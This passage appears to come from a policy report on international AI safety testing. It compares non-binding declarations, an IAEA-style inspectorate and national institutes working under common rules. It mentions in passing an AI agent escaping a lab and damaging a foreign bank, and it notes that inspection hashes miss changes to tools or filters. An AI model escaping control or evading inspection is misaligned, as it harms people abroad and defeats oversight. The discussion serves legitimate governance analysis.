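AISI, the British institute, is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. That could help governments without their own testers sooner than any new institution could. But AISI tests closed models under agreements with their developers, so it may need a developer's permission to share what it learns.

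Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Britain will therefore ask other countries to support independent checks that no British law yet requires. Its negotiators would have a stronger case if Parliament had already made these checks compulsory.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the United Kingdom will also need American and Chinese support. The G20's most recent work suggests this will be hard to get. In a joint statement from their 2 September meeting in North Carolina, published by the US Department of Commerce, G20 innovation ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" while leaving room for international discussions. They used the same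 words in *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Britain could still argue that common tests respect sovereignty if each country carries them out itself, but an international body with its own right to enter American laboratories would be much harder to reconcile with that wording.

### None of these texts is binding

| Initiative | Known supporters | Who would test models | Status |
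|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Dialogue | 170 countries took part | Independent testers, in the view of the two safety leaders | Co-chairs' summary |
| Finnish and Norwegian call | 32 states and the European Commission | Qualified evaluators, perhaps with an international institution to verify results | Political appeal |
| Paris Call | 18 national leaders, 11 AI leaders | Independent evaluators, under the oversight of national authorities | Voluntary declaration |
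| Guterres's framework | Proposed by Guterres | Not specified | Governments have yet to write it |
| Bridgetown Call to Action | Issued by the summit | No evaluator named in the public accounts | Appeal for investment |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | Independent experts | Governments have yet to negotiate it |

None of these texts legally binds governments or companies. A company that signed the Paris Call and then turned testers away might embarrass itself, but no court or UN body could punish it for breaking the promise. Governments can still turn parts of them into law. The Paris signatories promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so what developers must do depends on how demanding those authorities are.

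Support is wider than it was a year earlier, especially among the governments that already test models. Eight of the Network's ten members, all except South Korea and the United States, were on the first list of signatories for at least one of the two calls. Those eight could start publishing comparable results without waiting for a treaty, but they would be doing so without the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

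### The case for an international inspectorate

The Finnish and Norwegian call comes closest to proposing an inspectorate. The usual model for one is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has checked since the late 1950s that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. A country declares how much material it has and where. Inspectors then measure it, take samples, and install seals and cameras. If the measurements don't match the declaration and the country can't explain why, the agency's governing board can report it to the Security Council.

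Some people in the industry want something similar. OpenAI has joined Anthropic in calling for an international AI watchdog, Gizmodo reports. In July 2026, employees of rival AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" development, according to Fortune (2026). Their statement did not ask any company to slow down at that point, but governments would need a way to verify a slowdown if they ever agreed on one.

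Under one possible AI inspectorate, governments would require developers to declare any model above a certain size or capability. Inspectors would examine it on the company's own servers, with its safeguards both on and off, and run agreed tests. They would report to all member states whether the model had crossed a threshold, and publish as many of their other findings as they safely could. If a company refused, its own government would have to act, and other countries could keep the model out of their markets.

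Supporters have a good argument, because the risk crosses borders. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can damage a bank in Barbados, as the incidents of 2026 showed on a smaller scale. The people at risk have no vote in California and no say in how carefully the laboratory tests its agents. Governments have a reasonable claim to know how another country's industry manages risks to their people.

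Small states would gain the most from an inspectorate. Barbados will probably never have enough specialists to test a closed frontier model, and developers have little commercial reason to give it special access. As a member, it would get the same findings as Germany or Japan.

The findings would also be easier to compare. In the Network's pilot, settings and software alone changed a maths score by more than six points, and a single inspectorate could use the same settings everywhere. It would reduce duplication too. If ten governments each tested 20 new models a year, they would carry out 200 evaluations, many of them nearly identical. One body could test each model once and use the time saved for harder tests.

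### Software is easier to copy than plutonium

The comparison with nuclear weapons has a serious weakness. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough to make a bomb possible, and plutonium is hard to produce and can be weighed. An AI model is a file, and one with 300 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 600 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could therefore never be sure they had counted every copy.

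Inspectors could do better by watching how companies train models. Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it takes a huge number of specialised chips in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could check chip purchases, power use and training records against what a company had declared. This would work less well if developers found ways to train dangerous models with much less computing power, or if a country spread the training over many smaller sites.

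Inspectors could also check that a company was using the model they had tested. They would calculate a "hash", a short code derived from the whole model file, which would change if the company altered even one weight. But inspectors would need to be on site, or have tamper-resistant hardware there, to be confident that the servers were running that file. The company could also give the same weights new tools or weaker filters, which would change how the system behaved without changing the hash.

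None of this would help once a developer had published a model's weights. An inspectorate would have to test open-weight models before publication, or it could only warn people afterwards.

### Secrets, speed and scarce experts

Companies would worry that inspectors might leak their designs, and governments have their own reasons for secrecy. A model that can break into a well-defended network is useful to an intelligence agency, and a test report could reveal how the model does it. It is hard to imagine the United States letting a Chinese official examine OpenAI's strongest model, or China letting an American official examine a leading Chinese one.

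The IAEA partly addresses this problem by letting a country reject individual inspectors. An AI inspectorate could also keep everything on the developer's servers and report only whether a model had crossed each threshold. AISI published the success rates, times and costs from its Zero Energy test, which gave other governments a great deal of information about the danger. But the less an inspectorate reveals about its methods, the more its members have to take its conclusions on trust, which American and Chinese officials would be reluctant to do.

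Speed is another difficulty. The IAEA came into being in July 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953. The UN's scientific panel has no power over anyone, yet governments took 17 months to appoint its members after promising to create it. Developers may release several generations of models in that time. Once an inspectorate existed, it would also have to test models quickly. AISI examined GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but a body that had to consult 193 governments about its methods could easily take months to approve a new test.

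Defenders of an inspectorate can reply that slow negotiations are a reason to start early. Governments could also agree once on the institution's powers and leave its technical staff to choose and update the tests. That would solve much of the problem, but only if governments accepted results from tests they had not approved.

A UN body would find it hard to recruit staff. Even the European Commission, with the money and legal powers of a large political union, is still short of specialists in its office for frontier models. The UN body would compete for the same few people with the Commission, the national institutes and the companies, which pay far more. If it recruited them, it might weaken the institutes that already do good work. Institutes could lend staff for a year or two at a time, which would be cheaper and spread experience, but those people might find it awkward to criticise companies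 that their own governments want to protect.

### What the United States could block

American opposition is the most serious obstacle to an inspectorate. Most leading developers are American, so an inspectorate without the United States could inspect few of the most important models. The US government could veto a Security Council decision, refuse to join a treaty and tell American companies not to cooperate.

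Nuclear inspections are only a partly encouraging precedent. The main nuclear treaty recognises five countries as having nuclear weapons, the same five that hold permanent seats on the Security Council. They never accepted the full inspections that other countries did, and they allow inspectors only into some civilian sites that they choose themselves. A similar bargain over AI would exempt the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, from full inspections.

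If enough other governments followed Macron's suggestion and made independent testing a condition of selling in their markets, American companies would have a commercial reason to accept it, whatever the US government thought. The US might retaliate, for example with tariffs. A small country acting alone would probably lose access to useful products without changing anything, so the idea depends on large markets acting together.

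The United States has also accepted narrower arrangements. It belongs to the Network, it tested Kimi K3 with Britain, and it agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei advised the Security Council to begin with agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Asking for a common test for that danger would be more realistic than asking for a general right of inspection.

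### National institutes under common rules

Governments could get some of the benefits of an inspectorate without creating one, roughly as they already do in civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well countries supervise their airlines. National authorities inspect the aircraft and license the crews, and governments can refuse landing rights to airlines from countries with poor supervision.

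For AI, the institute in a developer's home country could lead the tests, using methods all members had agreed on. A second institute would repeat a sample of the tests. Both would put their results in a shared repository like the one the Paris signatories promised, where officials in Barbados could read them. If ten institutes each led the testing of two models a year and repeated part of the work on two others, they could cover 20 models with 20 full evaluations and 20 partial ones.

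This arrangement meets several of the objections. Secrets would mostly stay in the developer's country, and the institutes could start with their current staff. American officials would still control the testing of American models, which is easier to reconcile with the G20's language about sovereignty. The Network has already written guidance on automated tests and could extend it to agents and dangerous capabilities.

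An institute might judge its own country's companies too leniently. The second institute is meant to prevent this, but it needs the same access to do so, and neither American nor British law gives a foreign institute a right to that access. A developer could therefore give access to its home institute and refuse the other. China's absence from the Network is another problem, because Chinese officials have no reason to trust rules they did not help write.

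Open-weight models would be the easiest to start with. The institutes could all download the same model, run the same tests and publish their results side by side without needing permission from the US or Chinese government.
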